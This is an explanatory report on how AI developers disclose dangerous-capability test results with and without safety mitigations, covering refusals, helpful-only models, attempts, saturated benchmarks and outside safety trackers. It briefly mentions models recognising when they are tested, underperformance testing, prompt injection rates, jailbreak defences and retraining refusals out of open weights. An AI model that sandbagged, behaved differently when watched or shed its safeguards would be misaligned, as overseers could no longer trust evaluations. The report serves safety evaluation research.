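Google asked each question on the multiple-choice tests several times, shuffled the possible answers and reported the share of correct responses. If Gemini 3 Pro refused as rarely as other commercial models did on Bowen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, refusals had little effect on its scores. But OpenAI's adjustment for refusals added about 7 points to Astra's score in virology troubleshooting, so a similar number of refusals by Gemini 3 Pro could hide a modest improvement over Deep Think.

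Occasional refusals affect the hacking results much less, because Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model refuses in 90% of attempts and succeeds in half of the rest, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are also independent, the model has about a 40% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and more than a 99% chance in 100. More attempts do not help if the model refuses that challenge every time.

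Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended. The model crossed the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because it failed all 13 of the newer, more realistic attacks. Google also dropped its older hacking puzzles because they added little to the key-skills results.

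The manipulation study gives more direct evidence of what the model would do. Some of the 610 participants talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to change their minds, with the option of using manipulative techniques. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether participants would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate tests, it used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals therefore did not prevent the test from working, whereas they did when OpenAI tried to test the safety-trained o1 on political persuasion.

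Google also drew on preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. The trial compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called the results a useful signal but gave no figures and did not specify whether the models could refuse requests.

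Google allows for some of these uncertainties with a safety margin, which Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's framework lacked. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it strengthens safeguards as though the model had. Such a margin could cover ability hidden by refusals, but Google says only that it accounts for the limits of its threat models and tests, and doesn't give its size.

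Google made safety results harder to interpret in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) by giving several of them as percentage-point changes from Gemini 3 Pro. A 2-point drop, for example, could be from 4% to 2% or from 40% to 38%. Google also reports that "unjustified refusals" remained low, but this doesn't help correct a weapons score for refusals, because a refusal to help with a weapon is presumably justified.

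### The unmitigated Gemini 4 Argon

In principle, Google's thresholds concern models before mitigation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify capability levels at which models could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". The word "additional" is somewhat ambiguous, because ordinary refusal training could count as part of the model rather than an additional mitigation.

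Google's wording was clearer for Gemini 4 Argon, which it first gave to selected partners in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's conclusion that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, and a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight.

This conclusion is about pre-mitigation capability, but it does not establish which version of the model produced the scores. A developer can test a safety-trained model, correct for refusals and then judge what the model could do without safeguards, as OpenAI did for several of Astra's biology tests. "Approaching" is also a vague standard, because several generations of models can approach a threshold without reaching it. Google's earlier rule depended on whether a model might have *reached* a threshold.

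Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in Argon's model card and 217 in the accompanying safety report. He welcomed the length but complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others so that Argon always came out ahead. He found that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, though the effect on its results was unclear.

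Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one part on the risk of misuse and another on safeguards. The misuse part covers capability thresholds, elicitation and outside testing, as well as deliberate underperformance for CBRN weapons only. The safeguards part covers which dangerous requests the safeguards detect and how well they withstand jailbreaks. OpenAI divides its internal reports similarly.

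Google reported that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than its predecessors, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, an article in the Italian outlet Punto Informatico. The article doesn't say what share of these prompts Argon blocks, but it does report that Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of prompt injection cases. Google also described three layers of protection against jailbreaks. One examines the request and the surrounding conversation, another looks inside the model for signs that a harmless-looking request is dangerous, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation.

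Google could compare Argon with and without some of its safeguards. Hindustan Times reported in *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* that Google planned to give trusted defenders a version "without cyber guardrails". Testing this version and the public one on the same hacking tasks would produce a comparison like OpenAI's of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue. Results from the defenders' version would be fully pre-mitigation only if Google had also removed the refusal training.

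Google released Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Argon's general release, initially to a small group of cybersecurity experts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but does not report whether Carbon's safeguards were on. The public version of Argon refuses to write exploits, so a product with the same safeguards would probably score far lower. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November 2026, has no card for Carbon, so Argon's documents are the latest detailed account of Google's practice.

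### Meta from Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark

Meta's one-sentence conclusion about chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1 includes no figures. Meta did report figures for CyberSecEval 3, its cybersecurity tests for the same generation. It described some of the tested models as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noticed that these models kept refusing requests.

"Guardrails" probably meant separate filters around the model, which a developer can switch off without changing the refusal training in the weights. In that case, the result lies between that of a helpful-only model and that of the full product. It shows what a user gets by skipping the filters but not by retraining the model, which is the important measure for a model that anyone can retrain.

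Meta's reporting did not clearly improve with Llama 4. Fortune compared the length and detail of the Llama 4 model card with those of the short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that safety experts criticised both.

Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its next major model, Muse Spark, in 2026. A dedicated report is a large change from a single sentence, and it made Meta's reporting comparable in form to that of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi) examines the report alongside documents from the other three.

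Samadi judges such documents by whether an outside reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the developer's judgement. For the reporting patterns, the first step includes which version of the model was tested. A claim that Muse Spark is safe enough to release could rest on a low score without refusals, on strong safeguards, or on both, and each would require different evidence. A longer report exists, but that alone does not establish which of these Meta has shown, and there is not yet a sound basis for crediting Meta with paired figures.

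Meta has released more models since then, including Muse Wonder in autumn 2026. A classification of the Muse Spark report would not automatically apply to them.

### xAI's separate tests of willingness and ability

xAI introduced its standard refusal test in the card for Grok 4, so Grok 3 had no published result on it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August, divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control. xAI reports both the model's behaviour and its safeguards, including refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. These results describe the model with mitigations in place.

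A month later, xAI repeated the refusal test for Grok 4 Fast. The test measures how willing the model is to help with serious crimes, including hacking, making weapons or explosives, and damaging critical infrastructure. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI ran all its evaluations on a near-final release checkpoint. This is more informative than Google's "similar earlier version" because it shows that the scores come from a release candidate and were therefore measured after safety mitigations were applied.

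xAI also claimed that its mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk". To check this, a reader would need to know how often Grok 4 Fast helped with the same requests before xAI added the mitigations. If it had complied with 80% of them and now complied with 2%, the mitigations would have done nearly all the work. If it had complied with only 3% to begin with, a final rate of 2% would show very little. A refusal rate for the release candidate is the same in both cases.

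xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is the company's latest card with a documented structure. It has separate sections on malicious use, loss of control and *dual-use* capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful work. The dual-use section covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI had moved on to Grok 4.7 by October.

Separate sections make it easier to distinguish what Grok will do from what it can do, but they aren't paired reporting, because they use different questions. Suppose a model complies with 1% of requests for help with a weapon and answers 60% of virology questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures would not give the chance that it helps someone build a virus, because the requests in the refusal test are openly criminal, while the virology questions may look like ordinary laboratory work and trigger few refusals.

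Grok 4.20 also has single-agent and multi-agent modes. A group of agents can divide a hacking task, check one another's work and try several approaches at once, so it may succeed where one agent fails. To compare two scores, readers need to know that the mode and the safeguards were the same.

### Why the pre-mitigation result matters most for open weights

As long as a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can fix a jailbreak after someone finds it. Once the developer releases the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it loses that control, and users can train the refusals away. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because others can download the retrained copy.

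In the earlier worked example, a helpful-only model solved 70 of 100 tasks and the safety-trained version solved 42. If the developer releases the weights, 42 is still the right score for an unmodified copy. But a person who wants help with the refused tasks has good reason to find or make a modified copy, so 70 is a better guide to the danger.

Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations of capability and refusal and consider what each means for a release. The table applies their reasoning to both kinds of access.

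| Dangerous capability before mitigation | Refusals after mitigation | Access through the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe, but future models need better refusals | May be safe, for the same reason |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

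The decision to release a model's weights depends mostly on its pre-mitigation results and hardly at all on its post-mitigation ones. Post-mitigation results are still somewhat useful, because many people will run an unmodified copy, and its refusals can stop casual misuse. But they can't justify releasing a model that is dangerous without its mitigations. Even a helpful-only score may understate what an open model can be made to do, which is why OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse.

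Outsiders can run these tests on open models themselves, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama 3, so missing pre-mitigation results are less likely to stay unknown for open models than for closed ones. However, outsiders usually get the weights only when the model is released publicly, so their results can inform later releases but come too late to prevent the first.

Developers can also argue that an open release adds little risk if a comparable model is already available. This may be true, but they need pre-mitigation results for both models to support it. Two models with the same post-mitigation score could differ greatly once users remove the models' refusals.

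A developer could try to make the underlying model less dangerous by leaving sensitive material out of its training data. Retraining that model to comply with harmful requests doesn't by itself teach it the missing material. The appropriate test is to evaluate a helpful-only version of the same filtered model, then try to teach it the missing material and evaluate it again. If it stays below the capability threshold both times, the developer has much better evidence than a high refusal rate that the underlying model is less dangerous.

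Open weights can also increase the risk from closed models, an effect that the open model's capability scores don't measure. Researchers and attackers can study an open model in detail, and Bowen and colleagues point out that attacks developed this way sometimes work on closed models too.

Customers may also be able to train the refusals out of a closed model if the developer lets them fine-tune it on its servers, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. The developer can screen the training examples, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past such screening. Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers have highly reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning of a model with dangerous capabilities.

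### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* is a survey by Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. In its summary of the survey, FAR.AI describes disclosure by open-weight developers as worse than that by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The published evidence on most of these developers is from 2025 and covers models they have since replaced.

DeepSeek published no safety evaluation in its model card for V3, and the Future of Life Institute found no biological or chemical tests for its later R1. Alibaba's card for Qwen-2 includes a post-mitigation test of requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, which Bowen and colleagues called "cursory". The institute's July 2025 comparison includes GLM-4 from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and lists no human uplift trial for the company. Neither that comparison nor Bowen and colleagues' survey covers Mistral,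 Amazon or Microsoft, so the table does not describe their reporting patterns.

In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's documentation does not address the point or is unclear about it. A dash means that the evidence described above is not enough to determine the answer.

| Developer and model | Date | Version tested for dangerous capabilities | What the developer reports about refusals | Pattern |
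|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Safety-trained model | More frequent than before; rate not stated | Post-mitigation only |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | – | – | Figures published; version unclear |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | – | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Final version and "similar earlier version" | Rate not stated | Post-mitigation only on some tests; verdict without figures on others |
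| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | More CBRN prompts blocked than before | Verdict on the "unmitigated model"; separate safeguard tests |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Not stated for CBRN; "without guardrails" for some cyber tests | Refusals continued in those cyber tests | Verdict without figures for CBRN |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2025 | – | – | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 2026 | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 2025 | – | No result on xAI's later standard test | – |
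| xAI, Grok 4 | August 2025 | – | Refusal and jailbreak tests | Post-mitigation for refusals |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Near-final release checkpoint | Standard refusal test | Post-mitigation only |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | – | Tests of malicious use | Separate behaviour and capability tests |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | 2024–2025 | None for V3; no biological or chemical tests for R1 | Not stated for V3 | Nothing for V3, or for R1 in biology and chemistry |
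| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | 2024 | Not stated | Low compliance on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | Nothing on dangerous capabilities |
| Z.ai, GLM-4 | 2025 | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – |

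## Can the figures be compared across developers and generations?

The figures usually can't be compared directly. Two scores are comparable only if the testers gave the same test to the same kind of model under the same conditions, and system cards seldom contain enough detail to confirm this. Even one company's scores may not be comparable across generations. In August 2026, OpenAI warned above a table of safety results that scores from its earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because its policies, graders and datasets change. The table also uses the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions OpenAI tested for the original cards.

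The safest comparisons are between scores in the same table of one card, or between results that a single outside tester obtained from several models.

### What has to match

Two tests with the same name can differ in difficulty. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to find out what went wrong in virology experiments. For the o3 system card, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% in the harder format. That 9-point gain did not appear in the format OpenAI used.

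Multiple-choice questions also allow guessing. If a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores 55% on average. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA as an open-ended test, so scores on that version can't be compared with scores on the original multiple-choice version.

Scores also depend on which version of the model was tested. Refusal training can lower a score, and an early snapshot may be less capable than the finished model.

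Tools, prompts and scaffolding usually raise scores, sometimes by more than a new generation of models does. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) gives an example from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had previously obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also describes a set of Meta's hacking tests on which other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. He chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

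Scoring rules can have a similar effect. A model that gets five steps of a six-step procedure right scores 83% under a rule that gives credit for each step and 0% under a rule that requires the whole procedure. A developer can also report the average of several runs or only the best one. If another AI model does the grading, the choice of grader can affect the score, because automated graders sometimes favour answers from their own model family.

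Scores are comparable only if developers also treat refusals the same way. Counting refusals as failures gives the lowest score, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. Active classifiers can reduce a score to nearly zero, or to roughly the score of a weaker fallback model.

Scores can still differ by chance when all these conditions match. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons. A model with a true success rate of 50% would often score anywhere between 33% and 67% on a test of that length, so a difference of a few points between two models would be very little evidence that one is more capable.

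### How several attempts turned 0.15 into 0.72

Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development, giving the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to Stein-Perlman.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.15, eight attempts give a chance of about 0.73. If DeepMind's score were a plain success rate and all the tasks were equally hard, eight attempts would be enough to explain the whole increase.

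Readers can't convert between one-attempt and ten-attempt scores without the success rate for each task, because real tasks differ in difficulty. An average of 0.15 on one attempt could become anything from 0.15 to 0.80 on ten, depending on how the successes are spread across tasks. For example, a model that always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 0.15 however many attempts it gets.

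The number of attempts a model gets affects comparisons between developers. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 200 attempts at a hacking challenge, while OpenAI gave o1 only 12 at each puzzle.

Stein-Perlman prefers several attempts because real users can try again or choose the best of several outputs. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts because it thought a model that passes a task 10% of the time could easily be improved to pass much more often. The case for several attempts is convincing for hacking, where an attacker can run the code and see whether it works, but less so for biology, where a novice may be unable to tell which of ten laboratory procedures is correct. In that case, the chance that at least one answer is right overstates the help the novice gets.

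The increase of 0.57 is far larger than many of the gaps between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores, such as the 2 points between the two versions of o1 on ProtocolQA. Safeguards can have a larger effect where they block most requests. But on tests that seldom trigger refusals, a change in the number of attempts could easily hide or even reverse the effect of safety training. If a developer gave the helpful-only version one attempt and the safety-trained release candidate ten, the release candidate could appear more capable.

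### What three cards disclosed in spring 2025

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out a standard for the details that a developer should publish about each test. It applies to question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, and its authors consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

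- how the test relates to a threat;
- how the testers built and graded it;
- which model they tested and how they drew out its abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how people or other comparison points performed;
- what the developer concluded.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one it partly satisfies. All the details must be in the report itself, although a developer can withhold sensitive ones if an independent body has seen them and provides a statement about them.

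Three criteria are especially important for pre-mitigation results. The first requires the developer to state whether it tested the version it released, and whether the tested version had all, some or almost none of its safeguards. For full credit, a developer that tested only a different version must also estimate how its capabilities differ from those of the released model.

The second criterion covers the safeguards active during each test and any attempts to get past them. For full credit, the developer must describe how thorough those attempts were or explain why it made none. It should also disclose how much refusals affected the results, for example by giving the number of refused questions. The third criterion covers elicitation, including prompts, tools and further training. For full credit, the developer must also report limits on computing resources.

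To meet another criterion, a developer must report results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or state that it did not run such tests. McCaslin and colleagues think developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, but a developer can meet this criterion without doing so.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts worked separately, and then all three authors settled any differences. Reed and colleagues also invited the companies to comment. The number of applicable criteria varies by test. For example, a test with automated grading doesn't need details about human graders.

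| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, the model's best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, including VCT | 5 of 19 |

The developers reported different details about similar tests. On VCT, Google gave confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance, but omitted human experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores without confidence intervals. OpenAI clearly explained its changes to ProtocolQA, but not how choosing the easier VCT format might affect the results.

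Across all three cards, at least one test partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' count, and at least one fully satisfied eight. No card met the other seven. The most notable omissions were:

- an example question from any of the tests;
- full details of elicitation;
- specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

The missing elicitation details matter most for comparisons. Without them, a reader can't tell whether one model outscored another because it was more capable or because its developer worked harder to elicit its capabilities.

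The comparison has some limits. Its three authors also helped to write STREAM, and they chose cards that were among the most detailed. The companies published those cards before the standard existed, so they were not trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues recommended similar reviews of later cards, but no application of STREAM to the 2026 cards is widely known.

The wording of the criterion on model versions is still a useful guide for reading newer cards. Anthropic's description of the versions used in its Mythos 5 biology tests nearly meets the criterion. OpenAI's hacking scores for Astra and Google's results for a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro would probably not meet it.

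A broader review, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found the same lack of detail. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average for access and resources, which includes whether testers had a model with or without safeguards, was 0.35, and 13 reports scored zero. Four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44, so the level of detail can vary considerably between reports from the same developer.

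*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. More than 96% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the review's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover far more than dangerous-capability tests, but they suggest that independent checks are rare and that different organisations' scores may not agree.

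### Different meanings of "pre-mitigation"

Developers can mean different things by "pre-mitigation" results. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no requests and is at least about as capable as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. Pre-mitigation o1-preview did not meet the second condition in the search for the Ebola sequence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful-only may reduce its performance.

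A critic in an online discussion argued that the results OpenAI called "unmitigated" came from a partly mitigated model. In the critic's view, the model had already been through a first round of safety work, but red teamers had not yet found its remaining weaknesses and OpenAI had not yet fixed them. A truly unmitigated test, by this standard, would show what someone could do with stolen weights. Testers could use unlimited jailbreaks, manipulate the model's internal workings, train it further on dangerous tasks or merge it with another model.

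OpenAI's account of o1 only partly supports this objection. The pre-mitigation o1 had its own post-training, so it was not an early version of the safety-trained model, although OpenAI had filtered its training data. But the critic would let a developer make a model harder to retrain before the test, so it seems reasonable to allow filtered data too.

The stronger part of the objection concerns further training for a particular attack. OpenAI came closer to the critic's standard when it trained versions of gpt-oss for misuse. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but the review's narrow scope excluded anything OpenAI could not implement in 14 business days. Even the gpt-oss results therefore depend on how much time and skill went into the attack. A score for gpt-oss after such training is not comparable with one for an ordinary helpful-only model, although neither model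 has working refusals.

### Saturated tests and broken series

Once a test is saturated, a small gap between the two versions of a model reveals little. If mistakes in the answer key cap scores at 95%, a helpful-only model at 95% and a release candidate at 94% might still differ greatly on harder questions. The scores show that the release candidate seldom refused, but not whether safety training reduced its ability. The gap is still useful if the helpful-only model is near the ceiling but the release candidate is not.

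*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight developers. It distinguishes publicly described benchmarks from other tests, such as private question sets and uplift trials. These benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

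Benchmarks are the easiest tests to compare across companies and over time, but by June 2025 most of the public ones were saturated and no longer distinguished between models. Of the three most common, only VCT was not saturated. Private tests could be harder and might still distinguish between models, but outsiders often knew too little about them to interpret or compare the scores.

The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 shows the problem with private tests. People with only internet resources scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help attackers but doubted that this explained all the omissions.

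They also found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would perform on another company's private test. Independent testers can provide comparisons across companies. The UK's AI Security Institute had compared five models, and the research organisation RAND had tested more than 30 across several studies. But such comparisons were less frequent than model releases, and some did not name the models.

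Ho and Berg concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. The argument works because a low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a high score is ambiguous.

When a test becomes saturated, the developer has a good reason to replace it, but results on the new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose safety training lowered an old model's score by 20 points on the old test and lowers a new model's score by 5 points on the new test. Safety training may now suppress less, or the new questions may trigger fewer refusals. Readers can't tell which unless the developer runs both models, before and after safety training, on both tests.

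Results from the same test can also become less informative from one model generation to the next. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic used the test again for Claude 4 without repeating this warning. Anyone who read only the Claude 4 system card could have given the result too much weight.

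### Checking one figure

The o3 card's 59% on VCT shows how to check a published score before comparing it with another:

1. **Which test and format did the developer use?** OpenAI used an early set of questions with one answer to select. Scores from SecureBio's later format are not comparable.
2. **Which model took the test, and with which safeguards?** OpenAI tested both helpful-only models and launch candidates for this card. Reed and colleagues refer only to "o3" when they discuss the score, so a reader needs to check the label in the card.
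3. **Which tools did the model have, and how many attempts?** Some versions of o3 could browse the web. A score with browsing should not be compared with one without it.
4. **How did the developer count refusals and blocked answers?** Even a few refusals can matter if two scores are close.
5. **How uncertain is the score, and could the test be saturated?** OpenAI gave no confidence interval. The identical scores for o1 and o3 may mean that this format had stopped distinguishing between them.

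In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes. If Astra took the same test as o3, it scored lower than o3 by the first figure and higher by the second. If Astra took the harder format, its score should be compared with o3's 44%, and it scored higher by either figure.

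## How did outside trackers rate this disclosure?

Outside trackers rated AI developers on a wide range of safety practices, and most gave pre-mitigation results little weight. FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute recorded which developers had tested a model without refusals. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, mainly scored other practices. Google DeepMind came first in a ranking by AI Lab Watch's author, although Google had published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, its main model at the time.

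### Who tested a model without refusals

Bowen and colleagues' March 2025 survey for FAR.AI addresses the question most directly. They checked which pre- and post-mitigation results each developer had published for its models, but gave no overall score. Only OpenAI had published both, for o1.

The survey is now mainly a record of models from 2024 and early 2025. FAR.AI's blog version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, was already out of date when it appeared on 17 July 2025. FAR.AI wrote that OpenAI had promised a system card for o3, which OpenAI had published three months earlier with some paired results. The blog version does cover two newer models. FAR.AI found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 and only basic post-mitigation tests for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

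The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For each edition, it gives a panel of experts evidence sheets, including one on elicitation. In July 2025, the institute recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only models. It found no evidence that either had also trained its models for specific dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did a month later with gpt-oss.

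The Future of Life Institute's entries for the other companies changed considerably by the next summer. The table compares its July 2025 entries with those in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested a helpful-only model | Opus 4.7: helpful-only versions in CBRN and AI research tests |
| OpenAI | Tested a helpful-only model | GPT-5.5: versions with fewer refusals, given to outside researchers for biology, chemistry and hacking |
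| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | Gemini 3.1 Pro: none listed |
| Meta | None mentioned | Muse Spark: helpful-only or similar versions in CBRN and social engineering tests |
| xAI | No tests reported | Grok 4.1: versions without safeguards in dual-use tests |
| Z.ai | No tests reported | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Not in the table | Not mentioned |
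| Mistral | Not in the table | Not mentioned |

Meta made the largest change. It ran its chemical and biological tests on Muse Spark, a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, and its consumer product, Meta AI. Meta concluded that the unmitigated model met its "high risk" threshold and that mitigations reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". These verdicts resemble the two ratings on OpenAI's first scorecard, which OpenAI abandoned in 2025. They don't establish that Meta published scores with and without mitigations for the same test, but Meta clearly disclosed more than the single sentence it published for Llama 3.1.

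xAI also changed its practice, or at least described it better. It had run all its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on a near-final release checkpoint in September 2025. Two months later, according to the institute, it tested versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards on dual-use capabilities.

In 2025, the institute recorded that OpenAI had tested a helpful-only model itself. In the later entry for GPT-5.5, the elicitation sheet mentions only the versions that OpenAI gave to outside researchers. But another sheet in the same edition of the index also lists a version with fewer refusals among the models OpenAI used for its hacking tests, so a reader who checks only one sheet can get the wrong impression of what OpenAI tested itself.

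Google DeepMind is the only one of the five large Western developers with no helpful-only model in either column. The institute credits it with using other forms of elicitation, including longer reasoning, tools and prompts over several turns. Google also let outside testers use models with the safety filters switched off, but switching off the filters leaves any refusal training in place. OpenAI and Meta told the institute that their outside testers could use a helpful-only or base model.

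The institute separately records whether a company released the same version it used for its final round of tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did, while Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards and described the changes. A company can test several versions and release only one, so a "yes" doesn't identify which version produced a particular score.

### How much the index counts it

The Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six areas. Elicitation is one of six indicators for risk assessment, and the institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give it. If a reviewer weighted those six indicators equally, elicitation would count for just under 3% of the overall grade. Testing without refusals is only one part of elicitation, so it would count for less.

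Reporting capabilities before mitigations can have little effect on a developer's grade. xAI received a D− for risk assessment even though it had tested versions without safeguards. Google DeepMind received a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, even though its elicitation sheet listed no helpful-only model. These grades are reasonable because the panel also had to judge the range of tests, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws. The institute criticised xAI for publishing nothing on AI research and development.

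Changes in a company's grade are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for risk assessment. Both dropped to a C+ the next summer, while Google DeepMind stayed at C+. Yet in July the institute praised the "strong elicitation" in some of Anthropic's tests, after advising the company in December to improve its evaluation methods, including elicitation. Two reviewers had left the panel, one had joined, and the companies had released new models, so the lower grade is not good evidence that Anthropic disclosed less.

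Another indicator in the same area comes close to requiring a pre-mitigation result. The institute says developers should run human uplift trials without built-in safety filters to learn the worst harm a model could enable. It found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models it examined in 2026, though Anthropic had run two for the earlier Opus 4.6.

The institute also looked for outside experts hired to check the quality of a company's dangerous-capability tests, and found none at any of the nine companies. This weakens the whole index, because the institute has to assume that companies' reports are true without being able to verify them. If a company called a model "helpful-only" but the model still refused often, its entry on the elicitation sheet would probably be the same as if it rarely refused.

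### Why DeepMind came first in 2024

Stein-Perlman's work for AI Lab Watch includes a ranking of dangerous-capability testing and a much broader scorecard. His *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, from September 2024, lists good practices, including tests of helpful-only models. It describes fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools as core parts of elicitation, and training a model on tasks similar to the test as only a "bonus". One reader objected that such training was essential.

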